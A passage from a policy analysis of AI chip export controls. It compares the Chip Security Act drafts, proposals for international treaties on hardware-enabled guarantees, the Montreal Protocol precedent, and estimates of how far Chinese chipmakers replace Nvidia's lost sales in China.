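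Later versions gave producers more time and more choice. The Michigan Republican Bill Huizenga offered a longer text for the annual defence bill in June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would give Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported data-centre chips. The mechanism could be any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
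- periodic statements from an American company, or another firm that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all the chips, if it controls them continuously
- location checks using signals to a trusted server
- anything else that Commerce thinks can show with "significant confidence" that the chip has not reached a forbidden country.

Commerce could require different mechanisms for different regions and companies. Letting operators vouch for their own chips would suit the large American cloud firms, which run their own data centres abroad. A Malaysian operator could do the same only if Commerce found that operator reliable.

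The bill doesn't order Commerce to require a kill switch, any other mechanism that might hinder what the chip can do, or location checks that need physical changes to hardware. It therefore covers Burga's first kind of feature and largely leaves out his second.

| | Burga's proposal | U.S. House of Representatives, June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| A chip without the feature | 200 a year per buyer in riskier countries without a licence | No export |
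| Location checks | Count towards a certificate from 60 days | One of several options, within a year |
| Limits on use | Count towards a certificate from 10 months | Not ordered |
| Reports of tampering | Compulsory for the exporter | Commerce may require them |
| Easier access | Up to 1,700 chips a year | Commerce must report on whether to relax the controls |

Requiring a security feature gives producers a far stronger incentive to add it than certification does. A designer that refused would lose every export of data-centre chips, so even an expensive feature would be worth adding. But a requirement gives producers no reason to exceed the minimum, because it does not reward better features. Congress has tried to address this by telling Commerce to develop incentives for improved mechanisms, without specifying any.

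Once every exported chip has a mechanism, having one no longer gives a producer an advantage over its American competitors. If Commerce relaxed the controls, as in the last row, all of these producers would benefit, and so would buyers in the countries concerned.

### Deadlines and inspections

Some supporters of the bill think it is too slow. Rehman (2026), who has no legal background, compared the May 2025 bill with the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, and found that the main deadline had doubled from 180 days to a year. If the bill became law in December 2026, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to require anything. Improved mechanisms could take about four years, because Commerce would have two years to study them and two more to require them.

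The year would include public consultation, a report to Congress after 210 days and a draft rule after 270. Consultation helps producers, who would otherwise have to guess what Commerce will accept. But a year seems long for location checks, since Burga thought 60 days was enough. Rehman points out that the deadlines are maximums and wants the public to press Commerce to move faster.

Rehman also objects that the audits need only be "periodic". An operator that knows the date can prepare, which is why nuclear inspectors make surprise visits as well as scheduled ones. Preparing for a chip audit is harder, though. The owner of a nuclear site may only need to move out something that should not be there, whereas a chip smuggler has to bring the missing chips back or find convincing substitutes. This is particularly hard if the auditor checks each chip's identity and not only the number of boxes.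 But a few weeks' notice would still help an operator that had lent its chips to someone nearby, and surprise visits would cost Commerce little more than scheduled ones.

The June text also says the final rule "may" include a duty to report suspected tampering, which the March version required. Since May 2025, the bill's text would have allowed Commerce to keep a record of where each exported chip is and who uses it, but has never required this. Rehman would make the record compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty as well as catch smugglers.

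### The industry's case against it

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives telling him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

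Nvidia's own actions support him. On 30 November it said it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software can show where chips are during US government audits. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, which adds that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse. This shows that the method works at some scale, but not that it would catch a smuggler trying to defeat it.

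A producer may oppose a security feature that it can build because it fears losing foreign customers to a rival that doesn't track its chips. A legal requirement removes American companies' fear of losing customers to each other, since all of them must comply, but they could still lose customers to Huawei. Nvidia can also reward customers for accepting monitoring. Tom's Hardware reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia must join Nvidia's monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. This resembles Burga's certificate, except that Nvidia sets the terms and decides how strictly to apply them.

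Opponents also warn that buyers will avoid American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman recalls voting in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building a separate supply chain and advertising satellites with no American parts. He now regards his vote as a mistake and sees the same danger in the chip bills. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

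The satellite example is a good warning against strict rules that apply regardless of what a producer does. It is weaker evidence against Burga's idea, because a satellite maker in 1998 could not earn lighter treatment by making its product more secure. Huawei's figures are for China, where American companies already need licences, so they are weak evidence of whether buyers in Brazil or Thailand would reject an Nvidia chip because it had location software.

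The June text addresses the worry about competition by letting Commerce waive the requirements. Commerce would have to find that they unduly burdened American competitiveness and harmed national security, and that its other powers could not deal with the volume of foreign chips outside the rules. It would also have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative analysis. Producers would then have a reason to collect evidence of sales they lost to Huawei.

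### The defence bill of December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. In July, the leaders of the Senate's version of the defence bill planned to include it with two other measures, according to a report that Jim Banks's office (2026) republished. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. The other, the Match Act, would limit sales of chipmaking machines to China, including by foreign companies. Rocco reported in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls* that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed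 all three.

A different chip measure had already failed in the final stage of negotiation, when the two chambers reconcile their versions. In 2025 Nvidia led a lobbying campaign, with White House backing, that got it removed from the defence bill. The measure would have given American companies first claim on AI chips, ahead of buyers in China.

This time the measures got through. The last lawmaker whose agreement they needed was Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, and he gave it on 3 December. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg the bills had changed very little. The Chip Security Act would still direct Commerce to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

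Negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December, and both chambers still had to pass it. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65%. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Marketplace that President Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants its military spending.

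## The case for an international agreement that shuts out uncertified chips

The Chip Security Act would apply only to chips exported from the United States, so Huawei could keep selling untracked ones in any country that allowed them. Some researchers therefore propose that a group of governments require the same features in AI hardware and restrict trade with countries that don't. Most of these researchers worry less about smuggling than about the AI systems people might build, so they want features that would show where a chip is and also show or limit what it does.

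### Three versions

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, proposes that the United States act first. The plan in the appendixes to his *Keep the Future Human* would give hardware makers that operate in the country or do business with its government about a year to build certain controls into their chips and the software that drives them. Its examples include a chip that connects only to other chips on an approved list and one that stops after a licensed amount of work.

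Any cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations per second (about 1,000 H100s) would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. A cluster of that size would take nearly four months at full speed to do 10²⁵ operations, the threshold above which Aguirre would require companies to register a training run.

Stronger requirements would follow, and then the United States, China and any other country that can make advanced chips would negotiate a treaty. Members would hold their own producers to rules at least as strict as the American ones and restrict sales of high-end hardware to non-members. A producer that refused to comply would be breaking US law at first, and later the law of every member country where it operated.

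In 2025, a series of three reports for the British research agency ARIA set out a more general design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would carry a second, "guarantee" processor inside a protective casing. This processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, or stop the chip from breaking agreed rules. The third report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), proposes an international body to set the standard and oversee production.

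A chip factory would have to accept inspectors, and might need the body's authorisation before its machines could make any other design. Aarne and Petrie expect other governments to retaliate against cheats, but leave open whether governments would require the guarantee processor in all new data-centre chips or only in those going to riskier buyers.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published its Plan A in July 2026. *AI 2040* describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow down AI development and let each other verify it. Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write the plan, lists its chip rules in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Factories and their customers would register with the government and submit to inspections, and customers would need permission to resell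 chips. Eventually, software in the chips would let either the US or the Chinese government halt them.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the US and Chinese governments would order companies that design or make AI chips to supply only licensed customers. A producer could hardly refuse, because nearly all of these companies are in the United States, China or a country that depends on one of them.

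### How membership changes the reward

In the certification model, the most a producer will pay to add a feature rises with the share of its sales made in member countries, so each country that joins increases the incentive to add it.

But that assumes certified producers can still sell to everyone. If members also stop selling to non-members, a producer whose country joins earns s × Q × (m − c), where s is the members' share of world demand, Q is what the producer could sell worldwide, m is the profit per chip and c is the cost of the feature. A producer whose country stays out keeps the other markets and earns (1 − s) × Q × m. Joining is therefore the better choice for the producer when:

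c < m × (2 − 1/s)

With the $15,000 profit per chip used earlier, the limits are:

| Members' share of world demand | Highest worthwhile cost if members only bar uncertified chips | Highest worthwhile cost if members also stop selling to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7,500 | $0 |
| 60% | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| 70% | $10,500 | $8,600 |
| 90% | $13,500 | $13,300 |

Refusing to sell chips to non-members gives countries that need chips a reason to join the agreement, but gives countries that make them less reason to join. If members buy less than half the world's chips, joining is unprofitable for chip-making countries, however little the required feature costs. Once almost every country has joined, refusing to sell to the rest makes little difference.

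The average also hides which countries matter. For Huawei, which sells mostly in China, the reward would depend almost entirely on whether China joined.

A plant outside the treaty gains more as members comply more fully, because it avoids the cost of the required feature while its strongest competitors leave its market. Suppose non-members buy 1 million chips a year, 800,000 of them from Nvidia. If Nvidia's country joins and Nvidia obeys the export ban, the outside plant can sell everything it can make and raise its prices.

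A non-compliant producer's market shrinks as more countries join the agreement. Suppose its plant and chip designs cost $10 billion, and it earns $15,000 per chip. It has to sell about 670,000 chips to recover the money. That could take less than a year in a market of 1 million chips a year, but it would take nearly seven years in a market of 100,000 a year, and the chips would be badly out of date by then.

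### Trade measures against an outside plant

Members could refuse to buy an uncertified plant's chips, but this would have little effect on a plant that sells mainly at home. Refusing to sell it chipmaking equipment would hurt it more. *AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's commentary on a draft treaty, explains why the treaty would presume approval for sales of chips to members but not for sales of chipmaking equipment. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, but a country that joined, built factories and then left could keep making chips for much longer. The treaty would bar sales of both chips and equipment to non-members.

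The commentary also suggests that members could stop non-members from renting their chips or using their AI models. This would give a country without a chip industry more reason to join, but it would also send more customers to the outside plant. A treaty aimed mainly at rival producers should probably let non-members rent chips that inspectors can monitor, because this takes customers away from the plant.

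Few existing proposals deal with chip plants outside the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds export controls on AI chips in three, export controls on chipmaking equipment in two, and limits on non-members' remote access in one. The three do not include Aguirre's plan, although it also has export controls on AI chips.

Members can also make joining more attractive. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, offered a small reward of this kind. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025), the rule would have let most countries import about 50,000 H100s' worth of chips between 2025 and 2027, and up to twice as many if they aligned their controls with American ones. But it gave those countries no way to reach the top tier. Under Plan A, governments that joined would get a share of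 computing power and data centres on their own territory.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments have tried this kind of treaty before. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987 they agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and aerosol cans that damage the ozone layer. Factories could have moved to countries that stayed out, so the protocol restricted trade with non-members in steps:

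| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 1989 | The protocol took effect |
| January 1990 | Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members |
| January 1993 | Members had to stop exporting CFCs to non-members |
| May 1993 | Members began banning imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners, from non-members |
| November 1993 | Members decided not to ban products made with CFCs but no longer containing them, because a ban was not feasible |

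The Montreal Protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states had ratified it, and those states had to account for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controlled. In the chip example, if members made up two-thirds of the market, joining would be profitable for producers as long as it cost no more than $7,500 per chip, even with a ban on sales to outsiders. A chip treaty could use a similar threshold so that early members don't bear the costs while most buyers are still outside.

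Every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009, but scholars disagree about how much the trade restrictions contributed. The economist Scott Barrett argued that they were decisive because, once enough countries had joined, staying out meant losing export markets, and the threat was credible enough that members hardly had to carry it out. South Korea, which had expanded its own CFC production and exported many goods that contained the gases, joined in 1992.

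The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that governments had been willing to make the early cuts anyway. Money may also explain why some countries joined. China and India held out until 1990, when members promised a fund to cover developing countries' costs. China then joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both joined after the import ban had started and before the export ban did, so either the trade bans or the fund could explain their timing.

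Producers' interests also helped. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, could sell substitutes once CFCs were gone. Nvidia would get a similar benefit only if a treaty forced owners to replace their old chips.

The Montreal Protocol on CFCs is a more encouraging precedent for bringing Brazil into a chip treaty than for bringing in China. Far fewer countries can make advanced chips than could make CFCs, so most countries would lose more by staying out of a chip treaty than they would have by staying out of the Protocol. But China has a large home market and its own chip industry, and it could supply other countries that stayed out.

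In November 1993, the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided that it was not feasible to ban imports of products made with CFCs but not containing them. An agreement on chips would face a similar problem. Customs officers can find CFCs inside a refrigerator, but an AI model contains no trace of the hardware that trained it. Members could ban uncertified chips at the border, but they would find it much harder to ban AI services produced with them.

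The protocol also let members trade with a non-member that could show it met the same limits. A chip treaty could likewise certify producers in non-member countries that accepted inspections. That would give Huawei, for example, a reason to comply before its government joined, though only to the extent that it wanted to sell abroad.

### Chips made before the rule

A treaty on new chips would make old ones more valuable, since their owners could use them without supervision. Buyers who expected the treaty would have a reason to stock up, and a long notice period would give them more time. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled in a year, one year's notice would double the number of uncertified chips. This problem would fade as the old chips wore out, but for the first few years it might be the largest gap in the treaty.

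Aguirre expects software and firmware updates to bring many existing chips under the rules, and new hardware to provide the lasting solution. Aarne and Petrie would start with a census based on chipmakers' sales records. They would register even fairly weak data-centre chips, because registration is cheap, and hope to recall some chips to fit them with guarantee processors. Inspectors would make random visits to check that owners still had their chips and had not built them into an unregistered cluster.

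Plan A goes further, because the two governments would move existing chips to data centres open to each other's inspectors. It estimates that governments could find 98.5% of these chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78%) to the companies that own them. Governments could demand records that Epoch AI cannot see, but to reach 98.5% they would still have to find the owners of most of the other 4.5 million. Even then, about 300,000 chips would remain hidden.

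Smuggling makes the chip census harder. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, points out in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that the Chinese government cannot prove it is keeping a deal unless it knows where the chips in China are. He would therefore either enforce the present export controls or repeal them. A government could offer an amnesty to owners who declared smuggled chips, but buyers who expected one would have less reason to avoid smuggled chips now.

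Smugglers can also pass off new products as old stock. The Montreal Protocol allowed trade in recycled CFCs, and in the 1990s smugglers sold newly made gas as recycled. A register of individual chips would make this harder, since a new chip would need the identity of an old one.

### Consumer graphics cards and tradable permits

IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* warns that some gaming cards can replace data-centre chips for demanding work, though US controls largely exempt gaming cards. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt them too. They think inspectors and intelligence agencies would notice a company or government collecting enough cards to matter, and that recalling the cards already in people's homes would be impractical. They suggest that a small tax on general-purpose chips, or on chips with fast networking, could steer makers towards limited devices like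 games consoles.

Plan A would leave consumer devices alone unless output grew much faster. Plan A estimates that training one leading AI model would take 5% to 10% of all the phones and computers in the world. If output were on course to roughly double, governments could cap sales of ordinary consumer chips and make producers trade permits for them. Chips redesigned so that they could not train AI would be exempt from both. Alexander says that at present growth rates, output would double in the mid-2030s.

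The permits would give large producers more reason than small ones to redesign their chips. Suppose a redesign costs $200 million and a permit costs $30 per device. A company that sells 50 million devices a year would spend $4 per device on the redesign and save $26. A company that sells 1 million would spend $200 per device, so it would buy permits instead. As large producers redesigned their chips and stopped needing permits, the permit price would fall, which would help the small producers.

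If governments gave away the permits in proportion to past sales, producers would have a reason to sell as many old chips as possible before the cap took effect. Auctioning the permits would avoid that.

Producers would also have to guess where the line between consumer and AI chips will be in a few years. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that experts regularly lower its limit on computing power for training, because better algorithms let developers do more with less. A consumer chip that is exempt when it is designed could therefore fall under the rules while it is still on sale.

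### Trust, control and cost

Critics doubt that rival countries could trust the same chip. Aarne and Petrie take this doubt seriously, citing suspicions that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They suggest that rival blocs design the hardware together and justify each choice, or that each bloc supply its own guarantee processor and the chip lock itself if the two disagree. A second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost, or $1,500 on a chip that costs $15,000 to make. That would be well below most of the limits in the table above.

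They also warn against adopting one company's existing security system. Such systems are often tied to the rest of the company's hardware, so competitors could not easily copy them. A treaty that required one would reward its owner for being first and could shut out producers whose chips were just as safe. An open design would avoid these problems.

Whether owners could tamper with the chips is a separate problem, which depends on the chips' protections and on testing. For people who doubt the technology, Kokotajlo suggests a cruder alternative in which each side would build its new data centres in a third country near its rival, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that the rival could seize them if the deal collapsed.

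Another objection is that a few countries would control everyone else's computing. Under Plan A, a data centre in Brazil would presumably run only as long as both Washington and Beijing allowed it. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that a majority of countries "weighted by bargaining clout" would decide which AI training is unsafe. Alexander himself describes the other members as observers who would not really have a vote.

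Aarne and Petrie propose building rules into every chip that would bind all users equally, instead of a switch that one government could use against a particular user. But they concede that nothing in the hardware could stop a country with its own chip industry from making chips without the guarantee processor. Members of an agreement would have to keep renegotiating which chips needed the processor. The countries that make chips would have the most bargaining power in those talks, because they could leave and still have chips.

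Buyers in poorer countries would pay more for chips, or lose access if their governments stayed out of the agreement. Alexander guesses that Plan A would raise chip prices by a few percent, and says the price of computing power usually falls by about 30% a year. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 5% increase in less than two months. The comparison is weaker in a shortage like that of 2026, when some prices have risen.

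The cost of joining the agreement may be a bigger burden than the price of the chips. A small country would need inspectors, secure data centres and a register before its companies could buy any. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits, as well as a fund to help them comply. Ten extra years for AI chips would span several generations of hardware, and producers might move uncertified chips through the exempt countries. Paying for those countries' inspectors would be safer than giving them extra time.

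Many people who accept the aims of these plans doubt that the United States and China would agree to one. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to refuse. Beijing would see a deal that protected America's lead as containment. Plan A estimates a 5% to 20% chance that something like it will happen.

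Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own AI companies first and then invite China to match it. Aguirre's plan also starts with domestic regulation. If the hardware rules also applied to American companies first, those companies would have to pay for the required features in every market, and Huawei would not.

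## Who gets the sales that compliant producers give up

People who want to deny China chips and people who want to sell chips to China disagree mostly about backfill, meaning how many of the sales Nvidia gives up go to Huawei and other rivals. Chinese chipmakers sold far more chips in 2026 than before but still fell far short of demand.

### Nvidia's losses and its rivals' gains

*Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, by Baptista and Pan, gives the market research firm IDC's figures for AI chips shipped to China's data centres in the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei shipped 572,000, up from a little over 300,000. That left Nvidia with 34% of the market and Huawei with 28%. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7% and Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, had 5%. Nine of the 11 Chinese makers that IDC tracks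 shipped more chips than a year earlier.

Chinese chipmakers' revenue has grown. Huawei expects to earn about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Cambricon's revenue for the first nine months of the year rose 107% to 9.53 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion), according to 天极网's *寒武纪披露2026三季报* (2026). Smaller designers grew faster from a lower base. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) reports that MetaX's third-quarter revenue rose 367% and that Moore Threads' revenue was almost 19 times its level a year earlier.

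Estimates of Nvidia's remaining share of China's AI accelerator market differ widely. Huang has put it at zero. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* (2026) cites a forecast of 8% for the year from the investment bank Bernstein, and a forecast from the research firm TrendForce that leaves about 10% for all foreign suppliers combined. IDC's estimate of 34% is much higher, but IDC did not say which Nvidia chips it counted or whether it included smuggled ones.

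Nvidia shipped 2.2 million chips to China in 2025, according to one count reproduced by Tom's Hardware. Bernstein put Nvidia's Chinese sales that year at about $8.2 billion, according to ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. Together, these figures imply about $3,700 per chip, but the H20 sold for roughly $12,000. Either the count includes many cheap cards or the revenue figure leaves out many expensive smuggled chips.

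### What Chinese factories can make

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with as much computing power as 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's.

Memory is the main limit. Epoch AI worked out how many chips each source of memory could support:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
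|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese-made, in place of high-bandwidth memory | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory that Huawei stockpiled, or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

About a third of the year's chips depend on foreign memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile of that memory to run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

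Manufacturing capacity is the other limit. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's newest chips with older machines and gets fewer working dies from each wafer than TSMC does. SMIC's co-chief executive expects a severe industry-wide capacity shortage in 2027 that lasts until the middle or second half of 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026).

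When a factory is full, extra demand raises prices instead of output. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. Cambricon's third-quarter revenue doubled to 3.53 billion yuan, but analysts had expected 6.26 billion. Lianhe Zaobao's *季度营收远低于预期 中国晶片制造商寒武纪产能受限拖累增长* (2026) attributes the shortfall to a lack of factory capacity and memory. Cambricon also held 11.67 billion yuan of inventory at the end of September, more than its revenue for the previous nine months, which is consistent with many of its chips waiting for a missing part.

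Buyers have not found enough Chinese chips to meet their needs. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500, a workstation card that American rules still let it sell to them, for over $35 billion. Nvidia told partners they might get only 5% to 10% of what they had asked for, according to The Indian Express's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Customers who expect rationing often order more than they need, so the true shortfall is probably smaller than these orders suggest. Some may also be ordering from Nvidia because their software runs better on its chips rather than because Huawei has none to sell.

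Chinese output has exceeded sceptics' estimates before. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (December 2025), McGuire tested his argument against an "aggressive" assumption that Huawei would make 800,000 chips that year, double the highest public estimate and four times the US government's. Huawei shipped 812,000 in 2025, according to the count in Tom's Hardware. McGuire's conclusion still held, because he had calculated that even 800,000 chips would give Huawei only about 5% of Nvidia's computing power. But many of the chips contained TSMC dies and Samsung or SK Hynix memory, which Huawei had obtained by stockpiling and evasion, so part of Huawei's apparent growth was business for foreign suppliers.

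### An estimate of the backfill share

The IDC figures imply that Nvidia shipped about 1.21 million chips in the first half of 2025 and all its rivals together about 690,000. A year later, Nvidia shipped 533,000 fewer and its rivals about 637,000 more. If every extra rival chip counts as backfill, the backfill share is about 1.2, meaning that rivals added about 1.2 chips for every one Nvidia lost.

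That calculation assumes that no company's sales would have grown without the new restrictions. Bernstein expects the Chinese market to grow by about 50% a year in value. If Nvidia and its rivals had all grown at that rate, Nvidia would have shipped 1.82 million chips and its rivals 1.04 million. Under that assumption, Nvidia gave up about 1.14 million sales and its rivals gained 290,000, so the backfill share falls from complete replacement to 0.25.

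Market shares are even less helpful, because they always add up to 100%. Bernstein forecast that Huawei would have 55% to 60% of the 2026 market without H200 sales, and that with them Huawei would have 45% to 48% and Nvidia 30% to 35%. This forecast is consistent with no backfill at all, because if Huawei and the other suppliers sold the same amount either way, Nvidia's absence alone would raise Huawei's share to about 60% or more.

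An estimate in computing power takes some guesswork. McGuire considered a scenario in which Nvidia sells China 3 million H200s in 2026, and an H200 has the same TPP as an H100. He also says that China provided 20% to 25% of Nvidia's revenue before the controls. A fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 4.6 million H100s' worth. On the Chinese side, suppose that all the other makers together match Huawei's computing power, for a total of 1.76 million H100s' worth. The backfill share then depends on how much of that output exists only because of the controls:

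| Part of Chinese output due to the controls | Nvidia gave up 3 million | Nvidia gave up 4.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Half | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| All | 0.59 | 0.38 |

The bottom row is close to an upper limit, because China was subsidizing its own chip industry long before 2022 and its factories would be busy even without export controls. A share between 0.1 and 0.3 seems most likely for 2026. The share would be higher if many of the Nvidia chips that IDC counted were smuggled B300s, since Nvidia would then have lost fewer sales.

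The share is probably even lower in dollars. Huawei's AI revenue should rise by $4.5 billion this year and Cambricon's by about $1 billion, while Huang says the Chinese market is worth $50 billion. Their combined increase is 11% of that figure, before counting smaller makers, although Huang has an interest in giving a large number.

These estimates concern the ban on selling chips. The controls on chipmaking machines and memory have the opposite effect. Without any American controls, Huawei could order chips from TSMC and memory from South Korea, and would probably sell more than it does now.

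The share of Nvidia's forgone sales that Huawei replaces may also fall before it rises. It will fall if Huawei loses its supply of foreign memory in 2027 while Nvidia keeps growing, but Chinese memory production should catch up after that. Under Epoch AI's most optimistic assumptions, Huawei would produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. That would be a small fraction of world supply, but if China would otherwise have bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2028 output, Huawei's 2030 production could replace 60% to 90% of those purchases.

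How many of these sales go to Huawei depends largely on software. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips with help from the company's engineers, failed, and went back to Nvidia. But it released its V4 model in April 2026 with software tuned for Ascend, and Alibaba and Tencent offered V4 to customers within hours. Epoch AI thinks such work could improve Huawei's programming tools, which remain years behind Nvidia's. Customers who switch tend not to come back, so the most important backfill may not show up in this year's sales.

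Some of the money for Chinese producers' future factories comes from customers other than those Nvidia had to refuse. CXMT, the main Chinese maker of high-bandwidth memory, forecast a profit of at least 131 billion yuan (almost $20 billion) for the first nine months of 2026, after a loss a year earlier. Global Times' *China's semiconductor companies report strong earnings in first 9 months* (2026) reports that the company attributed this to demand for AI computing and a worldwide shortage of ordinary memory. CXMT would have earned most of that money whatever the US had decided about Nvidia's exports.

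### China's own limits on buying

China's government prevented some of the sales that Nvidia lost. After the US government let the H20 back into China in August 2025, large orders never came. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of the company's earnings call. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* (2025) reports that Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s in 2024, and that Beijing had blocked or discouraged the use of Nvidia's chips on security grounds.

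McGuire argued in December 2025 that the refusal was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. The same month, the Trump administration agreed to sell a better chip, the H200, and Beijing mostly refused that too. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that officials let several large internet companies have about 10,000 each while holding back the 600,000 in Hong Kong. Beijing may still be holding out for Blackwell chips, but if it wanted only computing power, it would have let the H200s in. The Vanguard USA reports that Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told TechCrunch that China had largely refused delivery before Nvidia stopped shipping.

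Beijing seems to want enough foreign chips to keep its AI companies going, but not so many that they stop buying Chinese ones. Officials reportedly told companies that they could get a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, for training models, but should favour Chinese chips for running them. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes reports that some buyers must get 70% of their chips from Chinese makers to import the other 30%. Under such a rule, a shortage of Chinese chips would also limit purchases of American ones, since a company that could find only 700 Chinese chips could import only 300.

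The H200s in Hong Kong amount to about two-thirds of all the chips that BIS had approved by May. Beijing was keeping them out, so relaxing American rules further would not have got them in. American law blocks Blackwell chips first, and nobody knows how many Beijing would admit if Washington lifted its ban. It makes little sense to divide the lost sales between the two governments, because when both can block a sale, removing one block may change nothing.

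TrendForce's forecasts show the effect of China's policy more clearly. In December 2025 the firm expected Chinese makers to take about half of their home market for high-end AI chips in 2026. It later raised this to nearly 90%, citing the government's encouragement of domestic chips, even though BIS had eased its review of H200 sales in January. American restrictions helped create that policy, but China kept it after the January easing.

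CNA reports that an H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, in mainland China by the end of October 2026, around three times its price a year earlier. Small numbers of H200s reached the mainland through intermediaries. China's import limits have thus let smugglers charge a premium for a chip that American law allowed Nvidia to sell.

### Chipmaking tools

Rival suppliers should replace lost sales faster in chipmaking machines, because companies in several countries make them. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 were narrower than the American ones and did not include the American ban on servicing machines in advanced Chinese factories.

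The companies' annual reports show roughly what followed. These figures are sales to China in billions of dollars, converted from local currencies, for the financial years nearest to 2022 and 2024. Naura sells almost entirely in China, so its figure is for all its sales.

| Toolmaker | 2022 | 2024 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials (United States) | 7.3 | 10.1 | about 40% |
| Lam Research (United States) | 5.3 | 6.3 | under 20% |
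| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | about 4 | about 6.5 | over 60% |
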